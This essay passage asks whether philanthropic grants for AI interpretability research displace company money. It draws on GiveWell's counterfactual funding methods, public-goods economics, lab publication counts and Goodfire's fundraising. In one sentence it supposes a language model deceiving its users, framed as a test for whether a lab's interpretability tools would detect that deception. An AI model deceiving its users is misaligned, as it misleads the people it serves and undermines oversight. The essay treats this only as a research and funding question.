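# Does philanthropic money for interpretability displace company money?

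## What do funging, crowding out and additionality mean?

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network does its task well, but the people who trained it may still have little idea how it arrives at an answer. Researchers look for the internal parts that carry particular pieces of information and test what those parts do.

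Three kinds of private funder pay for interpretability research. Philanthropic foundations make grants to university groups and non-profit institutes. The largest such foundation in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Labs (companies that train frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) employ interpretability teams because the work can serve both safety and their products. Venture investors buy shares in start-ups that hope to sell interpretability tools.

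Foundations, labs and investors have overlapping interests, so a foundation may pay for research that a lab or an investor would have paid for anyway. Judging what a grant achieved means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the grant. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs grants to global-health programmes such as malaria medicine, has published detailed attempts at this comparison since 2011. The same method applies to AI grants.

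### One study and two payers

Suppose a lab plans to pay a university group $500,000 to study how a language model stores facts. Before they sign a contract, a foundation gives the group $500,000 for the same study, so the lab can keep its money.

This is possible because of fungibility, which means that money given for one purpose can free the recipient's own money, or another funder's, for a different purpose. If the lab cancels its commission and spends the $500,000 elsewhere, the foundation has been funging, because it has paid for something another funder would have paid for, and that funder's money has gone to another use. The lab's $500,000 is freed money.

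GiveWell uses "crowding out" and "funging" more or less interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. Crowding out happens when one party's spending on an activity makes another party spend less on it, so whether it has happened depends on how broadly the activity is defined. If the lab uses its freed money to commission a different interpretability study, the foundation has funged on the original study, but the lab's interpretability spending has not fallen and the field has gained a study. If the lab spends the money on a data centre instead, its interpretability spending has fallen by $500,000, and the foundation has crowded out that spending.

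Additionality is the extent to which a grant causes work that would not otherwise have happened, or would have happened later or in a different form. In the example, the grant has zero additionality if the lab would have paid for the same study at the same time and published the results. The grant adds something if the lab would have run the study two years later, or would have kept the results private, whereas the foundation requires publication. The displacement rate, d, is the share of a grant that other funders would have supplied for the same work. If the lab would have covered only half the cost, d is 0.5.

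Outside money can also lead a lab to spend more of its own money on interpretability, which is called crowding in. Suppose the lab had no plans for the study, but the foundation pays for a first stage and the results persuade the lab to pay for a second. Leverage is a related idea, in which a funder causes other funders to support a project with money they would otherwise have used differently. For example, a lab might agree to supply computing time if a foundation covers the salaries. The lab then gives up whatever that computing time would otherwise have achieved.

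GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) illustrates the two directions with a wedding registry. If a great-aunt buys the toaster, another guest doesn't have to. Guests who buy six of the twelve place settings may prompt someone else to buy the rest.

It can be hard to tell which funder is drawing in the other. GiveWell's 2011 post *Leverage in charity* describes a deworming charity that received donated drugs and told its donors that each dollar was "leveraged" because it had to cover only delivery. The Against Malaria Foundation did the reverse. It bought bednets and left shipping and distribution to others, who could then regard the nets as free. In such arrangements, each party can claim to have drawn in the other, and either may be paying for something the other would have funded. GiveWell knew of no reliable test, but its counterintuitive rule of thumb was that donors should be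 more suspicious the higher the claimed leverage. If one dollar seems to bring in nine from another funder, that funder is already covering 90 per cent of the project and would quite possibly have covered the rest. A foundation that tops up a project funded mostly by a lab should have the same worry.

### Counting another funder's money

When a second funder is involved, the cost of a result becomes ambiguous. A 2018 GiveWell post illustrates this with an invented case. A charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes the government, with certainty, to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. If the government had not paid for distribution, it would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. The charity's cost per life saved depends on whether the calculation includes the government's $5,000 and the 250 lives that money would otherwise have saved.

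GiveWell's approach in 2011 was to add up everybody's costs, which gives $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 per life. This approach is simple and hard to manipulate, but it counts the government's money as if the charity had spent it, and it leaves out the 250 lives.

Between 2014 and 2016, GiveWell instead discounted the government's costs. The government's alternative would have saved one life for every $20, while the pill programme saved one for every $10. Because the alternative was half as effective, GiveWell would have counted half of the government's $5,000. The total cost would then be $7,500, or $7.50 per life.

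The method GiveWell adopted at the end of 2017 counts only the charity's $5,000 as a cost and accounts for the government's alternative when calculating the benefit. If 1,000 people live with the charity's purchase and 250 would have lived without it, the purchase saved 750 people, at about $6.67 each.

GiveWell judged that this last method best captures the charity's counterfactual effect. It compares everything that happens with the charity's money to everything that would happen without it. The discount method goes wrong by adding $2,500 to the bill, which prices the 250 forgone lives at $10 each, the average cost across both payers. The charity can save a life for $6.67, and if the forgone lives are priced at that rate, the discount method also gives $6.67.

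The same subtraction works for funging. Suppose instead that the government would have bought and distributed the pills by itself, for $10,000. The charity's $5,000 now frees $5,000 of government money, which goes to the alternative and saves 250 lives. The pills save 1,000 lives with or without the charity, so those lives cancel out. The charity has saved 250 people at $20 each, through a programme it did not choose and may never hear about.

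### How often would someone else have paid?

Real cases lie between these two stories, so GiveWell estimates probabilities. In the 2018 post, it estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that a marginal programme of seasonal malaria chemoprevention (monthly courses of preventive medicine for young children in the rainy season) would go unfunded without the charity Malaria Consortium. The chance was only about 40 per cent for a marginal bednet distribution without the Against Malaria Foundation, because more funders were willing to pay for nets. The chance that somebody else would have paid was therefore about 30 per cent for the medicine and 60 per cent for the nets.

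GiveWell has since made such estimates country by country. The other likely funders are usually the US President's Malaria Initiative (PMI) and the Global Fund, an international financier of programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The table's figures for the medicine in 2024 come from GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Renewals in Nigeria, Burkina Faso, Chad and Togo*, those for bednets from its *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns*, and the newest estimate for the medicine from its *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad* (2025).

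| Programme | Place | Date of estimate | Estimated displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria medicine | Nigeria, states with PMI support | 2024 | 20% |
| Malaria medicine | Nigeria, other states | 2024 | 10% |
| Malaria medicine | Burkina Faso | 2024 | 50% |
| Malaria medicine | Togo | 2024 | 65% |
| Bednets | Democratic Republic of the Congo | December 2024 | 15% |
| Bednets | Nigeria | December 2024 | 20% |
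| Bednets | Chad | December 2024 | 25% |
| Bednets | Zambia | December 2024 | 25% |
| Malaria medicine | Chad | June 2025 | 10% |

GiveWell sometimes describes these numbers as the chance that another funder would step in, and sometimes as the share of each dollar that others would have supplied. The two are equivalent in expectation if half the money buys half the benefit. That is roughly true of bednets, but it may not be true of a research project, since half a study can be worth nothing.

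The estimated chance that another funder would pay can vary widely for the same intervention, and this affects decisions. GiveWell rated the medicine at about 30 times the value of cash transfers in Nigeria's Sokoto State and about 11 times in Togo. It said one important reason for the gap was that another funder was more likely to pay in Togo. The estimates also change with funding conditions. In 2025, GiveWell cut its estimate of that chance for the medicine in Chad from 30 to 10 per cent, partly because the Global Fund seemed likely to prioritise treatment over prevention as money grew scarce, and partly because the districts had never had the programme.

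Such numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. When a reader asked where the 20 and 65 per cent came from, a GiveWell staff member replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses", occasionally informed by checking what happened to programmes that GiveWell had turned down. For Zambia, GiveWell thought the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. These estimates are careful judgements by people who had talked to the other funders.

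They also have trouble with displacement that happens before anyone applies for a grant. When a funder gives every year, others learn to plan around it. GiveWell roughly assumes that its long history of funding seasonal malaria medicine adds 20 percentage points to the displacement rate in every country, because national programmes and other donors may have come to rely on GiveWell to pay.

A grant can displace another funder's spending without changing that funder's total budget, as the newest case shows. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) describes a $276 million grant that will pay for 92 million bednets. GiveWell counts only about 46 million of them as additional because it expects that, without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets. With the grant, the Global Fund still spends about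 $115 million, but all of it goes to delivery. A lab's interpretability budget could likewise hold steady while the lab stopped paying for the things a foundation had begun to cover.

### The net value of a grant

All this fits into one formula. Let G be the size of the grant, v the value per dollar of the work it pays for, and u the value per dollar of whatever the other funder does with its freed money. With the grant, the work happens and is worth Gv. The other funder has dG left over and produces duG with it. Without the grant, the other funder would have supplied dG of the work, worth dGv. The difference between the two worlds is

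Gv + duG − dGv = G[(1 − d)v + du].

The term (1 − d)v is the part of the work that would not have existed otherwise. The term du is what the foundation caused, usually unintentionally, by freeing up someone else's money.

GiveWell's pill example provides a check on the formula. The pill programme saves 0.1 lives per dollar and the government's alternative saves 0.05. In the version where the government would have paid for everything, d is 1, and the formula gives $5,000 × 0.05 = 250 lives. In the original version, each dollar from the charity brings in a dollar from the government. This is leverage, the reverse of funging, so d is −1 and the formula gives $5,000 × (2 × 0.1 − 0.05) = 750 lives.

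It also gives the right answer for a real programme. In 2024, GiveWell estimated that malaria medicine in Bauchi, Nigeria, was worth 21 times as much as cash transfers, after deducting 16 per cent for funging. Before that deduction, the figure was about 25. The displacement rate was 20 per cent. GiveWell rates the average Global Fund programme at roughly five times cash, and if PMI's money does about as well, the estimate is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 = 21.

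Nobody has comparable values of v and u for interpretability, so the following numbers are illustrative. The unit of value is a dollar of interpretability work, so v = 1, and the grant is $1 million with d = 0.5.

| What the other funder does with freed money | u | Net value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Something useful, though less so than the study | 0.4 | $700,000 |
| Something of no value | 0 | $500,000 |
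| Something mildly harmful | −0.4 | $300,000 |
| Something as harmful as the study is good | −1 | $0 |
| Something worse still | −1.5 | −$250,000 |

In GiveWell's work, u is practically always positive. Where the Global Fund would otherwise have paid for malaria medicine, GiveWell valued the money it might displace at about 14 per cent of the medicine's worth. Where a government would have paid, the figure was about 5 per cent. A high displacement rate therefore wastes a grant at worst, and it hardly matters if the freed money goes to something nearly as good. In an example from GiveWell (2021), a donor sends $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund anyway, and GiveWell moves $50 of its own to bednets, the next best option on its list. The donation displaces an equal amount of GiveWell's money, but the only loss is the difference in value between two good programmes.

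With a lab the sign of u is open to dispute. Freed money might go to other safety research, or to capabilities work, meaning research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful or useful as opposed to safer. A funder who thinks faster capabilities work is dangerous will put a negative number on it. How negative can u be before the grant does harm? Setting the net value to zero and solving gives the break-even point:

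u = −v(1 − d)/d.

At d = 0.5 this is −v, as in the table. At d = 0.2 it is −4v, so the freed money would have to do four times as much harm per dollar as interpretability does good. At d = 0.8 it is −0.25v, and at d = 1 any harm at all makes the grant net harmful. If displacement is high, what labs do with spare cash mostly determines whether the grant does good, but someone who is confident that displacement is low can largely ignore that question.

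Both v and u in the formula should be marginal values, meaning the worth of the next dollar, which can differ a good deal from the average. In a hypothetical example from GiveWell, the first $1 million spent on nets in a country saves a life for every $5,000, and the next $2 million, spent where malaria is rarer, saves one for every $8,000. The formula also assumes that the work is worth the same whoever pays for it. If the lab would have kept the results to itself, its version of the study has a lower value per dollar, w, and the net value becomes G(v − dw + du). With v at 1 and w at 0.6, a fully displaced grant whose freed money achieves nothing is still worth 40 per cent of its face value, because the results are public.

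A positive net value is not enough to justify the grant, because the foundation could use the money elsewhere. GiveWell therefore sets a funding bar, a minimum value per dollar that a programme has to reach. The bar was eight times cash for its top charities when it made the bednet grants of December 2024, and GiveWell reports a bar of six times its benchmark for the grant of May 2026. Coefficient Giving also tests opportunities against a bar where it can, but it may skip the full calculation for grants that are very small or hard to model, which seems to describe much interpretability research. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less* (abrahamrowe, 2025) extends the idea to organisations that steer other people's giving, arguing that what the money would have done otherwise often matters more than how good the chosen programme is.

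Let b be the value per dollar of the foundation's next best grant. The interpretability grant is worth making only if (1 − d)v + du is larger than b, so u has to exceed (b − (1 − d)v)/d. Suppose v is 1 and b is 0.6, so that the next best grant does 60 per cent as much good per dollar as the interpretability work itself. At d = 0.5, u then has to exceed 0.2, rather than −1 as it would if b were 0, so the grant is no longer worth making if the freed money does neither good nor harm. At d = 0.8, the freed money has to do more than half as much good per dollar as the interpretability work.

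## Which interpretability work would companies pay for anyway?

The displacement rate depends on what labs and investors would have funded if the foundation had kept its money. Interpretability work ranges from a tool that finds a fault in one chatbot to a theory of how networks store facts, and companies have much more reason to pay for some of it than the rest.

### Why a lab pays for interpretability

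The most obvious reason for labs to pay for interpretability is that they want their products to work. When a chatbot invents a court case, its developers usually have to change the training data or the instructions and see whether it stops making things up. If they could find the part of the network responsible, they might be able to fix it without changing the rest.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes several repairs of this kind. Developers could replace an outdated fact, make a model forget secrets it memorised during training, or block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Techniques for editing facts and erasing memories already exist, but they tend to make the model worse at other things. According to the memo, a better understanding of the network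 might limit this damage, but much of the commercial value is still unproven.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that regulation gives companies reasons both for and against funding interpretability. Several jurisdictions are considering rules that would require companies to explain some of their AI systems' decisions. A lab that understands its models better than its rivals do could comply more easily. But a regulator can hardly demand an explanation that nobody knows how to produce, so a lab may worry that progress in interpretability will make burdensome rules more likely.

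Companies have little reason to fund interpretability to impress customers, who will rarely notice an advance. Experts won't always be impressed either. The outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". But Delaney and colleagues expected impressive interpretability research to help a lab recruit engineers.

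A company might also pay for interpretability out of conviction. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that people can't stop AI progress but can change how it happens. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites him as projecting that it could take five to ten years to understand the insides of models reliably. A company that funds work this slow presumably cares about more than next year's sales.

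Delaney and colleagues left such convictions out of their analysis of incentives. Believing that AI is dangerous does not determine which research a lab should do, and profit may matter more as the financial stakes rise. They acknowledged that the amount of interpretability research might be due more to Anthropic's values and history than to incentives that all labs share.

### What three labs published

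Delaney and colleagues counted the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, to help funders avoid duplicating work the labs would do anyway. They looked on the labs' websites and ran a keyword search of titles on a preprint server. They included a paper if it appeared on a lab's website or if its first author listed the lab as an affiliation, and they assigned each paper to the one category that fitted it best.

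The first version of the results covers 61 papers, of which 17 (28 per cent) are on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a network's numbers into concepts and reasoning that people can follow. The corrected version covers 80 papers, 19 of them (24 per cent) in that category. One sentence in it still has the old figure of 12 out of 17 for Anthropic, so Anthropic's exact share of the 19 is uncertain, though it wrote most of them.

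The only larger category was work on human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. That research benefits labs quickly because it makes chatbots more helpful. Interpretability came second, although its benefits to a lab are indirect and slower to arrive.

A count of papers is a poor guide to spending. Labs can publish interpretability research without much risk, but a paper on defending models against attack could help attackers, so labs have more reason to keep that work private. Interpretability may therefore make up a larger share of the research labs publish than of the research they do.

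The figures are also more than two years old, and newer counts divide the field differently. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, up to March 2025. The companies produced 383 of these, and increasingly concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers the whole field and does not separate out the labs. Interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025, though the number of such papers may still have risen, while research on attacking or constraining models grew. This category is broader than mechanistic interpretability, so the 32.5 per cent cannot be compared with the 24 per cent from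 the three labs.

In the older study, Delaney and colleagues named three areas that might progress slowly without outside money, including multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from interactions between AI systems. They did not include interpretability, and they mostly saw no incentive that would make labs do much less of it. If they were right, an average interpretability grant has a higher displacement rate than an average grant for multi-agent safety.

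### Does commercial usefulness explain the money?

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, offered a cynical explanation for interpretability's popularity. At its peak, the space race took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The post suggested that interpretability might have a similar second use, because a lab that can see inside its models can find where they are inefficient and build stronger ones. As evidence, it quoted the paper on Hyena, a replacement for a compute-heavy component of language models that needs less compute. The paper had used tests from mechanistic interpretability to evaluate the design.

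Several commenters thought this explained only a small part of the funding. One argued that interpretability had not yet led to a major advance in capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. A paper announcing a new technique, such as the Hyena paper, was poor evidence that the technique was any good. This commenter thought interpretability is popular because researchers can make progress on it. Projects have clear limits and experiments produce results quickly, unlike in most alignment research. Labs' choices also depend on which ideas appeal to research leaders and whether a good researcher is free to pursue them.

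Another commenter guessed, partly from personal experience, that labs that say they worry about an AI takeover funded less than half of their safety staff for direct commercial reasons. They also doubted that mechanistic interpretability received much extra money for being a good commercial bet.

A third objected that the influence might be real but hard to trace. Interpretability research could change how engineers think about networks, much as a good textbook does, without leading to any identifiable product. The reply was that companies driven by incentives tend to neglect such diffuse benefits, so these cannot explain why labs spend money on the subject. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* also drew other explanations from commenters, which its author later acknowledged while standing by the main claim. Two of these were that labs find interpretability easy to evaluate and that it prepares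 people for ordinary machine-learning jobs.

All of this rests on impressions, but a foundation can decide a good deal without knowing why a lab pays for interpretability. A lab that pays out of conviction would have paid without the grant, just as a lab that expects a profit would have. The motive matters more for predicting which work the lab will choose and how long it will continue. A lab seeking profit will stay close to its products, while one with committed leaders may pay for research that isn't expected to lead to a product, though its support could end when a few people leave or lose an argument. A foundation should therefore estimate displacement separately for each lab, since an estimate that fits Anthropic may be badly wrong for another company.

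### What Goodfire's investors are buying

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, is the clearest sign that investors expect interpretability to make money. In April 2025, less than a year after its founding, it raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors and quotes Amodei, who called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making networks understandable and steerable. Anthropic has therefore paid for interpretability work at another company while running a large programme of its own.

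Goodfire raised $150 million in a second round in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Anthropic is not among the investors named in its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

Goodfire sells what it calls a "model design environment", a platform for examining a model, changing its behaviour and monitoring it once it is running. It claims to have halved one language model's hallucinations (confident false statements) by using interpretability during training.

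Goodfire also offers to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models. One of its first customers was Prima Mente, a health-care start-up whose model looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA. According to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026), the company found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments. The scientific literature had no data on what fragment length might reveal about the disease.

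Two rounds totaling $200 million are a lot of money for a young field, although they reflect investors' hopes, and the results above are the company's own account of its work. A foundation that funds a debugging tool for business customers, or a search for biomarkers in a medical model, may be paying for work that an investor would gladly have funded.

The money also reaches some less commercial work. Goodfire describes itself as a research lab at its roots and promises to keep investing in basic interpretability research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) reported in August 2025 that Goodfire and Anthropic were jointly organising a meeting of academic and industry researchers for later that month. So companies can compete with philanthropists even to fund workshops. But investors will eventually want a return, and a start-up can easily cut basic research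 that has no prospective customer.

### Why a model provider may spend too little

A company can profit from safety and still invest too little in it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how this can happen when several competing firms build on one company's language model. In the paper's example, travel agencies use the model to answer customers, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

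The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates a fee for access, decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, and competes for customers. The agencies bear the cost of accidents. The provider gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

Let n be the provider's safety training and k an agency's own. The agency's cost for each unit it sells is

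c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost from imperfect safety training, and β describes how quickly more training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how well the provider's general training carries over to an agency's particular needs.

Each agency wants a certain total amount of safety training and pays only for what the provider hasn't already supplied. If the provider does more, the agencies do correspondingly less, which is called crowding out. Until the agencies have stopped paying for their own training, the provider's extra work saves them money without making their chatbots any safer.

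Those savings are shared unevenly. Suppose there are m agencies, they pay the provider by subscription, and a unit of training costs everyone the same. The provider recovers only a fraction φ of the agencies' savings through its fees, where φ is its bargaining power, so it chooses

n = (φmρ)^(1/(1 − ρ)).

Setting φ to 1 in the same expression gives the amount that would maximise the combined profits of the provider and the agencies. With ten agencies and ρ at 0.5, this is 25 units. A provider with φ at 0.5 stops at 6.25 units, a quarter of that amount. These numbers are illustrative and assume that the agencies still do some training themselves. If the provider charges by usage instead, it recovers even less and the shortfall grows.

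The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to do more training, but each negotiates alone, and no single deal reflects what the extra training is worth to all of them. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider might help. The provider can also do less training than would be best for "market welfare", which adds consumers' gains to the companies' profits. Competition, however, generally leads the agencies to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, so the provider's underinvestment doesn't necessarily mean that the market as a whole spends too little.

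Tsoy's model is about training data, not interpretability, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. The gap between the value a company creates and the value it can charge for probably carries over to interpretability. It may be wider there, because a lab that publishes a general method also helps rivals who pay it nothing. Even when there is a shortfall, a grant may still fund work that would have happened anyway, as it would if a foundation paid for the first 6.25 units, which the provider was already going to supply.

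### Sorting the work by who would pay

The ranking below follows from these motives. It is a judgement, because no study has measured displacement separately for each kind of interpretability work.

| Kind of work | Chance that a lab would pay | Who else might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for the lab's own models | High | Investors, if other companies would buy the tools |
| Basic science | Moderate, and higher at labs with committed leaders | Governments, start-ups |
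| Methods for open-weight models | Low to moderate | Start-ups, if there are paying customers |
| Independent checks on the lab's claims | Low | Governments |
| Published negative results | Low, though the lab may do the research | Few obvious candidates |

A lab has good reason to pay for tools that work on its own models, because it keeps most of the benefit and can see everything inside the network. Outsiders usually can't see inside, because the paid APIs they use often hide the models' internal workings, as Strauss and colleagues note. An outside team would therefore need the lab's help to build such a tool, and a lab that wants the tool enough to help could probably pay for it. A grant might still get the tool built sooner if the lab's engineers are busy with something else.

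The benefits of basic science are distant and spread across the whole field. The Federation of American Scientists memo argues for federal money on the ground that industry is unlikely to take on risky research without quick commercial returns. It also quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who see a need for "significant investment in 'basic science'". A company that calls for more investment may be admitting that it will not pay for everything itself, or may hope that somebody else will. Some companies do pay for basic science, so a foundation should find out whether a particular lab already has people working on the question. Delaney and colleagues think university groups are well suited to this research because improving the techniques does not require the largest models.

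Much independent interpretability research depends on open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download and examine in full. A lab that keeps its own models closed has little reason to improve tools for studying other developers' models. If a method developed on an open-weight model also works on closed ones, the lab can use it for free once it is public, so it has less reason to fund the work. A company that releases open-weight models, as Meta has done with Llama, has more to gain from better tools. Start-ups like Goodfire may do work that a customer wants, but they have less reason to maintain free tools for everyone.

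Independent checks are different because a company that pays for one has a stake in the result. Suppose a lab claims its interpretability tools would reveal whether a model was deceiving its users. The lab may want evidence for this claim, but it would rather not pay for a test its tools are likely to fail. Delaney and colleagues make this argument about safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Hiring an outside tester does not fully solve the problem, since a tester who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Delaney and colleagues conclude that governments and philanthropists might need to support evaluations however much companies spend, and the same reasoning applies to interpretability claims.

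Who pays for a check can matter a great deal. If a check paid for by the lab is worth only a fifth as much as an independent one, and the money the lab saves does neither good nor harm, the grant keeps 90 per cent of its value even if the lab would have covered half the cost. It would keep only 50 per cent if the lab's check were just as good. These figures are again illustrative, and they assume that outsiders can see enough of the model to test the claim.

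Negative results show that a method fails or that an earlier finding does not hold up. A lab will often pay to learn that one of its tools doesn't work, so that it can avoid relying on it. It has less reason to publish the result, because writing a paper takes time and the result may embarrass the lab if it has promoted the method, or help a competitor avoid the same mistake. Strauss and colleagues argue more generally that companies have financial reasons not to investigate or publicise findings that could hurt their products. They also report that academic partnerships with companies typically require the company's approval before anything is published. A foundation may therefore be paying for an experiment that some lab has already run in private. The public result could still be worth the money if it stops other groups from working for a year on the same failed approach.

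## When would a lab cut its own spending because a philanthropist pays?

A lab that would pay for a study will not necessarily spend less when a foundation pays for similar work. For decades, economists have studied the closely related question of whether people give less to a good cause when others give more. They start from the idea of a public good, which many people can benefit from at once, whoever pays for it. A published interpretability result is close to a public good, since any lab can read it for free.

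### Why outside money might change nothing

In *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, Warr (1983) imagined people who divide their income between private spending and a single public good. They care how much of the good there is but not who paid for it, and each decides what to give while taking the others' gifts as fixed. Warr proved that moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total given unchanged, as long as nobody loses more than they were giving. The contributor who loses $10 gives $10 less and the one who gains it gives $10 more, even if one cares far more about the good than the other.

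The proof is short. Let Q be the total spent on the good. Each contributor gives until another dollar would be worth just as much to them spent privately. For any given Q, only one level of private spending meets that condition, so a contributor's private spending depends on Q alone. Call it f(Q), with a different function for each person. Each person's income minus their gift equals their f(Q), and adding this up over all contributors gives

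total income − Q = the sum of everyone's f(Q).

The equation includes total income but not how it is divided, so a transfer between contributors can't affect Q. If Q stays the same, so does everyone's private spending, and each person's gift changes by as much as their income does. By the same reasoning, if a government taxes a contributor $10 and spends it on the good, the contributor gives $10 less, which is called full crowding out.

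Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved a more general version and showed that it fails when a transfer is large enough to change who contributes, because the total then changes too.

Unlike the tax, a foundation's grant doesn't make the lab any poorer. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) reviews a version of the theory in which the amount of the good a contributor wants depends on its own wealth plus whatever others give. A grant therefore works like a little extra income, some of which the lab would spend on interpretability. Suppose a lab has a budget of 1,000 and wants total spending on interpretability to be a tenth of the sum of its budget and what others spend on that research. By itself it spends 100. If outsiders supply 20, it wants a tenth of 1,020, or 102, so it spends 82 and cuts 18. With a budget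 of 10,000 and a share of one hundredth, it would cut 19.8. Interpretability is presumably a small part of any frontier lab's budget, so a lab that cared only about the total would cut its spending by nearly the whole grant.

*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni 1988) showed that if people gave only for the reasons this theory assumes, the fraction who gave anything would shrink to zero as the economy grew, which is not what happens with real charities. This objection is weaker for interpretability, which has only a few large funders. Warr also noted that the proof does not carry over directly to two or more public goods. This matters here because labs and foundations both pay for several kinds of safety research. In the experiment *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, unexpected transfers within a group left its total contribution unchanged, although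 individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts.

### When a lab gains from doing the work itself

The assumption that contributors don't care who pays is the easiest to doubt. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, allowed for donors who also benefit from the act of giving, such as through a "warm glow" or relief from social pressure. These donors don't see someone else's gift as a perfect substitute for their own, so crowding out is incomplete.

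A lab gets more practical things from its own research, such as experienced staff and results it can keep to itself. How much these protect its budget depends on how they change as the lab does more. Suppose the benefit of another unit of research has a shared part, which falls by b with every unit that anyone does, and a private part, which falls by s with every unit the lab does. The lab keeps going until the benefit of another unit equals its cost. If outsiders then add T units, the lab cuts

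bT/(b + s).

If b and s are equal and outsiders supply 20 units, the lab cuts 10. But if the private gain is the same for every unit, s is zero and the lab cuts all 20. A constant private gain works like a discount, which makes the lab do more research to begin with but doesn't stop it from cutting when outsiders supply some. For the lab to cut less than outsiders supply, the private gain per unit has to grow as the team shrinks, as it would if losing the last two people who understood a technique hurt the lab more than losing two out of twenty.

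Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, observe that donors' motives influence how they respond to changes. A grant may therefore most easily displace money from a lab that funds interpretability purely because it wants the field to succeed, since that lab has the best reason to cut its own spending when a foundation pays. A lab that wants its own experts will keep paying them.

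### Companies with little or nothing to cut

Neutrality also requires everyone involved to be contributing already. A company that spends nothing on interpretability has nothing to cut, so a grant displaces none of its current money. A company that spends a little can cut only that much. If a lab does 12 units of interpretability work and outsiders supply 20 units that are perfect substitutes, the lab can cut at most 12, so at least 8 of the outside units are additional.

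However, the fact that a lab spends nothing on interpretability doesn't prove that a grant displaces no company money. The lab might have hired a team next year, and might decide not to because of the grant. Displacement can also be hidden at a lab whose budget is growing fast. If the budget would have grown from 100 to 150 units without the grant but grows to 130 with it, the grant has crowded out 20 units, even though the accounts would show only growth.

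### When outside work is a poor substitute

Much outside research isn't quite what a lab wants. *Differentiated Public Goods* (Chung, 2024) finds that when people have different preferences over different public goods, government contributions no longer crowd out private ones dollar for dollar. Interpretability is similar because a foundation may want an independent check on a lab's claims, while the lab wants a tool for repairing its chatbot.

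A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters. It leaves out the small income effect described earlier. A lab wants 100 units of useful interpretability. Outsiders supply T units, each worth k of the lab's own units, and a unit costs the same whoever produces it. The lab then does 100 − kT units itself, or none if that number is negative. The results for T = 20 are as follows.

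| Value to the lab of an outside unit (k) | Units the lab does | Lab's cut | Lab and outside units together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 95 | 5 | 115 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 120 |

In every row, the lab has 100 units that it considers useful. The extra 15 or 20 units are valuable only to someone who wants something the lab doesn't, such as a regulator who needs to know whether the lab's tools work. A low k is therefore good news for a foundation only if the research is valuable to somebody else, since research that is useless to everyone also has a k of zero.

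Even when a result is exactly what a lab wants, k may be well below 1, because using other people's research takes work. Leahy and Neary (2007) analyse this in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* for firms that learn from their rivals' research and development (R&D). A firm's own research cuts its costs directly and lets it use more of its rivals' research, which lowers the value of a unit of outside research relative to a unit of its own.

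Their formula also works for research from a university group. Suppose a unit of outside research is worth 0.8 of the lab's own once the lab has absorbed it, but the lab absorbs only half of each additional unit. Suppose also that each unit of internal work makes another quarter of a unit of outside research usable. Then

k = (0.8 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 1/3.

If k stayed at that level, 20 outside units would lead the lab to cut about 7.

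### When outside results make a lab spend more

Outside research can also push a lab's spending up, because the lab has to do research of its own to use it. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the title phrase for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. As an example from individual learning, they cite a study in which students who already knew Pascal learned another programming language much more effectively than beginners did.

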